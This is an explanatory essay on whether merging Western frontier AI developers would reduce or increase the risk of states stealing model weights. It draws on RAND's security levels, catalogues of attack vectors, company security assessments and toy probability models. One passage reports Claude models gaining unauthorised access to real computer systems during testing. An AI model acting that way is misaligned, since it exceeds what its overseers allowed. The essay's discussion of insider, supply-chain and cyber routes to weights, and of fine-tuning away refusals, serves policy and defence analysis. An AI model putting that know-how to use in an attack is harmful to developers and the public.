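# Does centralising frontier AI development reduce or increase the risk of model-weight theft by states?

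## What does centralising mean here, and what could be stolen?

A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models in the West, each with its own staff and security. Some policymakers and researchers have proposed replacing this arrangement with a single national project, run by the US government or in close partnership with it. Both supporters and opponents cite the risk of theft. China has strong reasons to want these models. One heavily guarded project might be harder to steal from than several unevenly guarded companies, but a rival intelligence service might also go to almost any length to get into it.

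### What a thief would take

A current AI model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns an input (say, a question) into an output (an answer). The model's weights are the numbers this calculation multiplies by. They start out random. In training, a program feeds the network huge quantities of text and other data and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the network's prediction. Developers call the first stage of training, traditionally the largest, pre-training. Later stages, such as fine-tuning, train the model to follow instructions, write software or decline certain requests. When training ends, the developer saves the final weights as a set of files.

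Nearly all the money spent making the model goes into producing those files. For a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, the files would total one terabyte. They would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second would move them in a little over two hours. Training the model may have taken tens of thousands of chips running for months. To use the model, a thief needs the files, a fairly short program that performs the calculation in the right order, and chips to run it on. The program is the easy part, because leading models share broadly similar designs and the layout of the files reveals much of the rest. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, although a state that wanted to run millions of copies would need a great many.

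Open-weight models, whose developers deliberately publish the weights, give a fair idea of what a stolen copy would be worth. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* explains that users can download and modify the weights, and gives a commercial example. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which had already done the expensive first stage of training. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they are published, and the same applies to stolen weights. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack is also trained into its weights, so whoever holds them can train it away. A thief can also avoid the developer's monitoring of users, which runs on the developer's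 own servers, by running the model elsewhere.

A stolen copy of the weights has most of the model's ability. Commercial models run inside other software that gives them tools and memory, which a thief would also have to steal or rebuild. The copy also becomes outdated as the victim trains better models. And the weights don't include the algorithmic insights used to produce them (which training methods work, which data help, which plausible ideas failed). These can be stolen separately, and an employee who changes jobs can take them along. A state with plenty of chips might even prefer them to the weights, because they would help it train the next model as well as run the present one.

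A developer can also acquire part of a model's ability without touching its files. In distillation, it sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to Yeni Şafak, the report describes Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. Distillation works through the same interface that paying customers use, so these are not claims that China has stolen American weights. Merging the companies would affect weight theft far more directly than distillation, which it would do little to stop unless the merged project also stopped selling access or policed its customers much better than the companies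 do now.

A developer may never learn that its weights have been stolen. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the model keeps working as before. The copying does leave traces, such as a log entry or a burst of outgoing traffic, but someone has to be looking for them. Developers also routinely copy their own weights onto large numbers of machines to serve customers, and an intruder with an employee's credentials may be able to make the theft look like one of these transfers. A state that succeeds has good reason to keep quiet about it. So the lack of a publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state would be fairly weak evidence that none has happened.

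### One project doing the pre-training

The question of whether a merger would make theft more or less likely comes, in its present form, from *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote the paper, considered racing between developers, the concentration of power and information security. They guessed, because of the concentration of power, that centralising would probably do more harm than good overall, but they reached no verdict on theft.

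Their definition is narrow. In the discussion under the post they explained that by "centralised" they meant "there's just one project doing pre-training". One commenter had argued that very involved regulation, with a central body deciding who may train which models by which methods, amounts to centralisation anyway. Davidson and Hadshar disagreed, mainly because sole control by one organisation was what worried them about power. The narrow definition suits the question of theft as well. A regulator could license every training run in the country and still leave five companies with five sets of weights behind five security systems. That is a case of multiple projects, however strict the rules. A single project exists only when one Western organisation trains the most capable models. (In practice "Western" means American here: Davidson and Hadshar assumed that no plausible developer of AGI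 exists outside the US and China, and counted Google DeepMind as effectively American because most of its data centres are in the US.)

A government can reduce several projects to one by merging them or by shutting down all but the leader. Forethought treats both as centralising, but they would leave a thief with somewhat different targets. A merger brings together the staff, buildings and suppliers of every company involved, and with them many of the ways a thief could get in. A shutdown leaves an organisation that may be no larger than today's leading company, plus the last models of the closed companies, which remain worth stealing until somebody deletes them.

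The proposals also differ in who would run the project and who would handle the weights.

A state-run project is the most drastic version. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. The government may not need formal nationalisation to do this. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A government that used those powers to take control of the supply of computing could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers and officials dispute whether the Act would allow this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or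 the courts.

A merged public-private project would keep a company at the centre. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketches one in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). In his sketch, a single corporation buys up its competitors with government approval, the government waives antitrust enforcement, and a licensing law shuts out everyone else. Bostrom does not say that one company would be better than several. To make it hard for the US government to confiscate the company, he suggests spreading its data centres over several countries and perhaps holding the weights abroad. A single project built this way would still have many sites that thieves could target.

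Davidson and Hadshar discuss a more limited form of centralisation, in which a "Pre-Training Project" trains the base models, tests them for catastrophic risks and does almost nothing else. To limit the project's power, more than five private companies would fine-tune the models, build products and sell access. The effect on theft depends on whether these companies would receive copies of the weights, which the sketch doesn't specify. The weights could stay in one place if the companies did their fine-tuning on the project's own machines. But if each company received a copy, there would be at least half a dozen places to steal the weights from, and much of the security benefit that people hope for from a merger would be lost.

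A multinational project could be modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run jointly, or on Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Bostrom sees espionage as a formidable problem for the CERN design, because staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. The problem eases if only allies join, but he thinks it could still be daunting. If the project included China, the most likely thief would be a member. Some commenters on the Forethought post liked that idea for this reason, while another expected governments to send spies into the shared project to help secret projects at home. Davidson and Hadshar thought it really unlikely that the US and China would agree to a joint project.

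### From the 2024 proposal to late 2026

The idea of a national project reached Congress in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission is bipartisan, and all 12 members voted for the report, but it only advises Congress and cannot set policy. Soviet spies infiltrated the original Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, despite its secrecy.

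The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended multiyear contracts and funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest grade in the system that obliges suppliers to fill defence orders first. Several competing developers could receive such contracts and go on training separately, in which case the programme would not count as a single project. Neither measure deals with security. The Commission wanted the US to reach AGI first, and keeping the result from China would have needed other measures.

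There is no public evidence of a single project in late 2026. Bostrom observed in 2025 that no national government was publicly known to operate a frontier AGI effort. At the end of November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging the US government to treat the security of the leading developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision, which suggests that the government did not already run them. A secret project is possible in principle, but frontier training needs data centres and power supplies so large that they are hard to hide.

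The US government has shown how far it can control AI developers without merging them. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. This is about as forceful as control over a private company gets, but it didn't reduce the number of developers or of places to steal from. Congress may yet take another course. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave them a mandate to act on AI, but call the shape of that effort unclear. The oversight that lawmakers have promised covers AI companies, chips and data centres, among other things, but doesn't include a merger of the developers.

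### The dispute over theft

Those who expect a single project to be safer point out that it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and access to the government's best protection. Some add that a thief can pick the weakest of several companies. Those who expect the opposite think a national project would signal to China that the US regards AGI as decisive, and so provoke heavier attacks, perhaps before the defences were ready. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because the government could strongly protect several companies or require them to have strong protection, and because a crash programme might hire so many people and open so many buildings that it had more ways in than the companies combined. Forethought concludes that one project's weights would be harder to steal but the motivation to steal them would be stronger, and that "it's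 not clear how these balance out".

It helps to split the question in two. One commenter on the post found it more natural to ask how expensive an attack would be, and how harmful if it succeeded, than to ask when it would come. The first question is about attack difficulty, meaning the money, skill, time and risk of exposure that a thief must accept for a given chance of getting the weights. RAND, an American research institute, grades a developer's defences on a similar basis, from SL1 to SL5. The second question is about damage, meaning the harm to the victim and the world if the theft succeeds.

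Motive, or how hard a state chooses to try, has to be a third quantity, because defences that stop a half-hearted attempt can fail against a determined one. Davidson and Hadshar originally wrote of China's "incentive" to steal. A commenter objected that at any given level of capability, the incentive is the same whether a company or a national project trained the model. They accepted that "motivation" was the better word, but replied that China would try much harder if it saw the US pool everything it had, since it would conclude that AGI was "the one thing that matters" and that the US was out to dominate. A merger could therefore change what China believes about the weights even if it didn't change their value.

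The risk also depends on who might steal the weights. Suppose a merger raised the cost of a promising attack from $10 million to $200 million (invented figures). Criminal groups and most small states would drop out. China's intelligence services could still pay, and the merger might make them want to. Forethought therefore thinks centralising is more likely to limit proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors, than to lower the chance of theft by China. The chance that anyone steals the weights could fall while the chance that China does stays level or even rises. So someone who worries mainly about terrorists with a stolen model could reasonably favour a merger that someone who worries mainly about China would oppose.

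## How well are AI companies protected against states today?

Knowing how hard it is to steal weights from AI companies now helps in judging whether a single project would be more secure. Most public discussion of the companies' security uses RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, to work out how different attackers might steal weights and what it would take to stop them.

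### Attackers and their methods

The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. Fifteen are familiar computer intrusions, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, undermining access controls, or finding a copy of the weights in a less secure place. Five target AI systems specifically, including distillation. Three give access to data and networks that should be closed to outsiders, such as networks with no internet connection. Seven are physical, ranging from planting a small device in an office to a military takeover of the building. Three exploit suppliers, and five exploit people, for instance through bribery, extortion or placing an agent among the job applicants. The researchers found real-world uses of the vast majority.

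Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights if a state bribes an engineer or finds a forgotten copy.

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. For each class, the table gives the rough size of an operation and the security level that should stop it. The last two columns count how many of the 38 attack vectors the experts rated, on a rough average, as more than 80% likely to work for that class, and how many they rated as 20% likely or less.

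| Class | Rough size of one operation | Level that should stop it | Vectors over 80% | Vectors at 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | 0 | 28 |
| OC2, lone professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | 0 | 23 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | SL3 | 2 | 9 |
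| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | 9 | 1 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | 20 | 0 |

The same state can appear in either of the last two rows, depending partly on how badly it wants a developer's weights. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year but reserve top-priority operations for a handful of targets. If China made a developer a top-priority target instead of a standard one, the number of attack vectors that the experts thought very likely to work would rise from nine to 20.

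These scores are easy to overinterpret. The experts were picturing an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security, and a frontier developer should do better than that. They also counted an attack as a success if it got the thief one useful step closer, even if several more steps remained. They agreed much less about states than about criminals and amateurs. Still, the scores show fairly clearly that some methods are almost entirely limited to states. Nine vectors have the lowest score for every class up to OC3 and a higher one for at least one of the state classes. (The report's own text gives eight, and its summary about a dozen.) The nine include armed break-ins, evading physical access controls and placing agents among job applicants. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these methods.

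The scores also describe one attempt, and a state can make many. Suppose a single operation had only a 5% chance of getting the weights. Twenty independent operations would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (The figures are invented, and real attempts aren't fully independent, because a defender who catches one may become harder to rob.)

A further attempt may also cost a state less than the budgets in the table. Intelligence services build up stocks of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, along with the infrastructure to exploit them, and reuse both across many operations. The added cost of attacking one more company can therefore be low. The main drawback may be that each use of a secret flaw risks revealing it.

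### What the security levels require

RAND (2024) lists the measures a developer would need at each security level (SL). At SL1, the developer does roughly what any competent technology company does, such as updating its software and requiring a second proof of identity at login. At SL2, it does these things thoroughly, keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, and encrypts them whenever they are transferred. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

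SL3 adds protection against insiders. The developer stores its weights in a few closely monitored places, reduces the number of people who may use them, and lets those people use them only through software that makes copying hard. It must assume that some attackers will have access or abilities it didn't expect, so it builds two independent layers of security. It also monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

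At SL4 the developer relies on hardware rather than software for the most critical protections. For example, it might physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes per second, which would still let a good deal of text through, a one-terabyte file would take about 116 days to leave instead of a couple of hours, giving defenders much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and not very disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. SL4 also requires vetting investors and using confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights even while it is using them.

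SL5 requires the strictest isolation. Except when in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security. The developer also either builds its own hardware and software or gets them from an extremely reliable source. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. It expected that some of the measures might take around five years to develop, and that achieving all of them would probably require help from the national security community.

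Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people working towards SL5, also thinks that SL5, unlike the levels below it, needs industry and government to build a solution together. But in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) doubted that the government could simply apply its usual methods. US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, a large share of the technical staff are not US citizens, and dividing information into strict compartments would make research too slow. A national project would face these problems too, perhaps more acutely.

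### Where the companies stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between completing SL2 and being solidly at SL3. A few advanced ones might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with them, since the companies don't publish their levels.

The best recent evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it. According to Daily Sabah, the FT relied on security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, both companies can stop most criminals but have less security than RAND recommends for defending against even a standard state operation, let alone a top-priority one.

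There are reasons to believe the claim despite its anonymous sourcing. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her and describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In that report, Anthropic conceded that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, though it has some reason to say that its competitors share it.

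The companies' replies in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) don't seem to dispute the rating. Anthropic says that defending against advanced state-backed threats will take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that requires government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI says that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

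The rating is still a judgement, because RAND wrote the levels as a guide and explicitly not as a compliance standard. Two competent assessors could place the same company at different levels. A company can also be ahead in one area and behind in another, so an SL3 company with one SL4 measure is still exposed in its other areas.

Anthropic was already making changes when the report came out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pre-training its next model from November to January, partly to protect weights better and partly to make its models behave more reliably. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Replacing outside software is close to one of RAND's SL5 measures, which suggests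 that Anthropic is working on parts of the higher levels before it has finished SL3. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. He also wrote, "We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with progress by January (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

The six-week delay gives a rough idea of how much security slows development. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead. The company is spending some of that time on work unrelated to theft, and its smaller research projects are continuing. But it started from around SL3, and the measures get more demanding at each level.

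### Known attempts

There is little public evidence of actual theft. Nevo and colleagues counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Neither looks like the work of a state. Thiergart mentions a Chinese engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents on chip design. Those were trade secrets, not weights, but the case shows that even Google, which many in the industry regard as a leader in security, could lose sensitive material through its own staff. The accounts of the Financial Times report describe vulnerabilities but no actual theft.

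The most suggestive claim comes from a report on American AI data centres by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, spent a year on the report and visited one data centre with former special forces personnel who specialise in cyberespionage. According to TIME, which saw a redacted version in April 2025, they learned of an attack on a leading US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The published account doesn't name the company or the attacker, or specify whether the intellectual property included weights. The story is second-hand and unconfirmed, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a case of China stealing a model.

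Overall, the Harrises found that security at the leading developers had improved somewhat but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". A former OpenAI researcher told them about two vulnerabilities that could have let a state steal weights, one of which had gone unaddressed for months after it was reported internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion, noting that criminal gangs had accessed the chipmaker Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

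Some of the weaknesses are in the data centres themselves. The Harrises warned that dozens of data centres might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security, and that China makes many of their critical components. They took no position on whether the US should start a national project, but thought that vulnerabilities in existing data centres could doom one that started then. A merged project would probably begin with the companies' present facilities and equipment, so it would inherit their weaknesses and need years to eliminate them.

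RAND gives further reasons to put little weight on the lack of a confirmed state theft. Most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts its researchers consulted said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already taken frontier weights, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard by now if so. Hearing nothing should still lower their estimate of theft, but only from 30% to 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 26%. The 20% is a guess, and it would be higher if the thief used the stolen model openly for business, because people might recognise it. An intelligence service that used it quietly for its own work would be much harder to catch.

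### AI on both sides of the attack

RAND's estimates date from 2024, when AI systems could do little hacking on their own. RAND flagged several attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and all five vectors specific to AI.

Most of the cost of a large cyber operation is the time of skilled people, who search for flaws, write code to exploit them, and then move through a network undetected for months. AI that does part of this work makes each operation cheaper or lets the same team run more of them. Attackers with few skilled people should gain the most, so a mid-sized state might be able to mount digital attacks that only the leading powers could manage before. AI is much worse at replacing the leading powers' other advantages, such as recruited agents, legal cover and access to telecommunications networks.

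In her 2025 talk, Thiergart cited as an early sign of the change that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which many had considered a high bar for AI. By the following year, attackers were using AI in real operations. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company disrupted over six months in which attackers had used its model Claude. Some of the attackers were suspected state-sponsored groups.

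Some incidents in testing give an idea of what a model without safeguards may do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during cyber testing, after testers deliberately connected it. In both cases the models were running without their cyber safeguards for the tests, and a thief could run a stolen copy in the same way. One successful theft could therefore make the next one easier. However, the incidents don't show how the models would perform against a well-defended target, or how much easier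 attacks have become.

AI helps defenders as well. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei said this was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. A developer has full access to its own code and can search it with its newest model before anyone else has that model. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the developer missed, and nobody outside the company can tell how many remain. AI is also much better at repairing software than at preventing bribery or replacing Chinese-made electrical transformers. If software becomes harder to break into, states may put more effort into targeting people, buildings and suppliers.

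Weaknesses in encryption could become a problem for both AI companies and states. According to ProtoThema, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. Developers rely on encryption to protect weights in storage and in transit. In 2024, RAND's experts gave states roughly even odds of exploiting a weakness in the encryption or authentication that controls access, but that estimate may become outdated.

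### Can anyone keep a determined state out?

RAND's experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every class of attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority state operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

One participant in an online discussion among AI safety researchers proposed a more precise definition of "state-proof". Weights would qualify if a Chinese effort to steal them, ranked among the year's three highest-priority cyberattacks, had an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. SL5 should provide roughly this much protection, which is less than the term "state-proof" suggests. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of theft would be about 5 to 11% in any one year and 23 to 43% over five years.

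Another participant, who had worked in formal security, thought even this was out of reach for a file in regular use. The participant said that RAND's list left out several standard espionage techniques, and that organisations would never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules it did include. From experience, the participant expected organisations to reject the experts' recommendations, adopt something far weaker and then treat it as equivalent. A government that cared enough could in principle prove that prediction wrong. The claim about missing techniques is harder for outsiders to assess, because the people who know most about what states can do are not free to discuss it.

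A model is harder to protect while it is in regular use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states, and it exempts weights in production from its rule of complete isolation. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could let anyone use a model under SL5. Isolation removes many of the easier routes to theft, but it doesn't guarantee security. RAND's experts thought a top-priority operation had a 60 to 80% chance of getting digital access to an isolated network at an otherwise ordinary company. Companies that sell access to their models would have to give up a large part of their revenue to isolate their best weights completely. A government project with no customers could do so more easily, if it was willing to keep its best model from almost everyone who might want to use it.

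## Is one project harder to break into than several?

If the leading companies are at roughly SL3, a determined state has a fair chance of stealing the weights from any one of them. A merger would change several things at once, including who runs the defences and how badly China wants to get past them. To isolate the effect of the number of targets, we can assume that the thief has a fixed amount of effort and that a single project would manage its security about as well as a typical company does now. The question is then whether theft would be less likely with one target than with several.

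### What a merger shrinks

Forethought points out that some of the attack surface grows with the number of projects and some with their total size. Each project has its own login system, security policies and software libraries (ready-made code that programmers build on), and a mistake in any of them could let a thief in. One commenter on the paper gave the example that a single project would have to check one set of libraries, instead of three somewhat different sets at three companies. A merger might also leave fewer models to protect.

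A single project would have fewer security systems than several projects but, as Forethought notes, not necessarily fewer components to secure. These components include staff, buildings and chips. If three companies with 1,000 employees each merge and nobody leaves, a foreign intelligence service still has 3,000 people it could try to bribe. The number of copies of the weights may not fall much either, because it depends largely on how many people use the models.

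Some weaknesses depend on both the number of projects and their size. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes people as generally the weakest part of a computing system, and mentions attackers who exploit a help desk to reset the password of an important account. If three companies merged, they would have only one help desk and one set of rules to get right. But that help desk would serve three times as many employees, which might make it easier for an impostor to pass for one of them.

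A merger would also shrink the attack surface only once the project retired the old systems. On the day of the merger, the project would still have three networks, and it would probably want to connect them so that staff could work together. A thief could then enter through the least secure network and reach weights that weren't accessible from there before.

### The weakest link

Another commenter didn't believe that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because their overall security would be that of the least secure project. If anything, this understates the risk. A thief who fails at the least secure company can still succeed at another, so the chance that at least one company's weights are stolen is higher than the chance for the least secure company alone.

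Scher, the commenter who had argued that very involved regulation amounts to centralisation, uses numbers he says are made up to show how several projects could be harder to protect than one. In his example, a thief has a 50% chance of breaching a single project. If it has the same chance against each of three companies, and the outcomes are independent, it fails against all three with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, and so gets at least one set of weights with a probability of 87.5%. Scher allows that the thief may have to split its effort, and may be less interested overall, which might reduce its chance to 33% per company. Its chance of breaching at least one would still be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

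For three companies together to match the single project's 50% risk of theft, each one's risk *p* has to satisfy 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.5, which gives about 21%. Each company's risk would have to be less than half the merged project's. With two companies, each one's risk would have to be about 29%, and with five, about 13%.

Scher also thinks uneven security makes several projects riskier than one. He expects a government project to care about security at least as much as the average AI company, but a thief can target a company that is below average. Unevenness alone has a fairly small effect. If the three risks were 9%, 30% and 60% instead of 33% each, the average would be the same, but the chance of at least one breach would be about 75% instead of 70%. Unevenness matters more if the thief can tell which company is weakest and concentrate on it.

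Hadshar replied to the weakest-link argument that the gap between one project and several matters less than how close several projects come to being secure enough, given the risk people are willing to accept. Suppose each of three companies had a 2% risk of theft and a single project had a 1% risk. The chance of at least one theft would be about 6% with the three companies and 1% with the single project. A government might reasonably tolerate either risk, accepting the higher one in return for other benefits of competition. At the risks in Scher's example, though, neither arrangement is close to acceptable.

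A government that wants fewer targets could also keep more than one project. If six companies each had an independent 20% risk of being breached, the chance of at least one breach would be about 74%. Reducing the six to two would lower that chance to 36%, and reducing them to one would lower it to 20%. About 70% of the total reduction would come from going from six to two.

### Splitting the effort

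The result of Scher's example depends heavily on the thief's chance of success falling from 50% to 33% per company. If the thief's full effort has a 50% chance against one project, what chance would a third of that effort have?

If every unit of effort has the same chance of finding a way in, given that the earlier ones failed, a third of the effort succeeds about 21% of the time. That is exactly the break-even figure, so the number of targets would make no difference. Scher's 33% implies diminishing returns, with the first third of the effort giving the thief about two-thirds of the total chance of success. The thief then does better by spreading the effort across several targets.

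Returns to effort could instead increase, for example if nothing works until the thief has placed an agent on the staff and studied the network for a year. A sensible thief would then put all its effort into one company and keep its 50% chance of success. Splitting that effort equally among three companies might give it only a 5% chance at each, and so a 14% chance of succeeding at least once.

Several companies are no harder to steal from than a single project if each is only as well defended as the project would be and its weights are as useful, because the thief can target one company and ignore the others. In Scher's example, the chance of theft from at least one of three companies should therefore be between 50% and 87.5%.

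It's hard to say where in that range the answer is. RAND's experts gave some evidence of diminishing returns, since a hundredfold increase in an operation's budget only roughly doubled the number of attack vectors they thought very likely to work. But a real theft needs several steps to succeed in a row, and small gains at each step can multiply into a large one. States also reuse software flaws and hacking tools, so they may not have to split their effort very much. That would put the answer nearer the top of the range, unless a state that can break into one company can usually break into the others too.

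### Shared weaknesses

Scher treats the three breaches as independent because the companies use different security measures, but this is only partly right. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes two ways into a model through the cloud infrastructure it runs on. The provider's systems may have a flaw, or the developer may have misconfigured its part or added vulnerable software. A misconfiguration is usually one company's own mistake, but a flaw at the provider could expose every developer that rents from it. A shared chip design, contractor or operating system could create the same risk.

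To see how much this matters, suppose that for some fraction *s* of the risk the companies all fall or all hold, and that for the rest they are independent. With a 33% risk per company, the fully shared case gives a 33% chance of at least one breach and the fully independent case gives about 70%. Mixing them in proportion gives:

33*s* + 70(1 − *s*) = 70 − 37*s*

Setting this equal to the single project's 50 gives *s* = 20/37, or about 54%. If the companies share more of their risk than that, the three together look safer than the single project. The table shows the chance of at least one breach for other values of *s*.

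| Risk per company | Nothing shared | Half shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 69% | 50% |
| 33% | 70% | 51% | 33% |
| 21% | 50% | 35% | 21% |

The 54% is a break-even point, not an estimate of how much the companies actually share. It also assumes both that the companies share weaknesses and that each one's risk falls from 50% to 33%, which are hard to reconcile. The main reason for lowering the risk was that the thief would have to split its effort, but if one flaw opens all three companies, the thief only has to find it once and needn't split anything. The more weaknesses the companies share, the closer each one's risk should stay to 50%. In the table's 50% row, shared weaknesses can at best bring three companies level with a single project. To get below 50%, something else has to reduce the risk, such as better defences or a less interested thief.

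Even if the companies shared no clouds or chips, their risks might not be independent. A 50% risk could mean that each attack is like a coin toss. It could also mean that nobody outside China's intelligence services knows whether they can beat current defences, and that they will beat either nearly all of them or nearly none. In that case, three companies with similar security would usually all be breached or all be safe. Since states hide their best methods, much of the uncertainty in any estimate is probably of this second kind. The 87.5% figure is therefore probably too high, although Scher's point that three companies are at more risk than one still holds.

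Merging several projects into one wouldn't remove the weaknesses they share, because the single project could rent the same cloud and buy the same chips. It would only reduce the number of additional weaknesses that projects create themselves.

### Models that aren't equally worth stealing

So far the calculation has assumed that a theft from the third-best company is as serious as a theft from the best. Scher calls equal capability "a bad assumption", but he makes it because one of the main arguments for having several projects is that they balance each other's power, which they can't do if one is far ahead. Close rivals provide more balance, but they also give a thief several models worth stealing instead of one main target.

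Unequal models could eliminate the advantage of a single project in Scher's example. Suppose the three companies' weights are worth 100, 60 and 30 points to the thief, who benefits only from the best set it gets (the values are invented). With an independent 33% chance against each company:

- The thief gets the leader's weights 33% of the time, which contributes 33 points.
- It misses the leader but gets the second company's weights 22% of the time, for another 13 points.
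- It gets only the third company's weights 15% of the time, for about 4 points.

The total is about 51 points. A single project with a model worth 100 points and a 50% risk of theft gives the thief an average of 50. If all three companies' models were worth 100, the total would be about 70.

However, a single project's model would probably be worth more than the present leader's, because the project could combine the companies' chips and know-how. A thief who stole it would also have the only Western model at that level. An employee today can take only the algorithmic insights of one company, but a well-placed person in a merged project might have access to what all the companies had learned, unless the project kept its teams apart and accepted slower research. An undetected intruder could also take each new frontier model as the project finished it, whereas an intruder in one of three companies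 would miss the other two companies' work.

### Three hundred staff or a thousand

All of this assumes that the single project is no larger than the companies it replaces. But Forethought warns that a very large project could be more exposed to theft than all of those companies combined.

One commenter objected that a fair comparison holds total resources fixed, and that a merger would then probably reduce the attack surface. The commenter accepted that a large national project would have more ways in than one company does today, but said the alternative to it is several companies. Hadshar answered with a toy example in which the government merges three labs of 100 employees each to beat China and adds far more funding, so the new project has 1,000 staff instead of 300. She gave a similar answer to the commenter who thought that more projects would mean more people who could leak secrets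 or turn out to be spies, saying that a national push to beat China might well employ more people in total.

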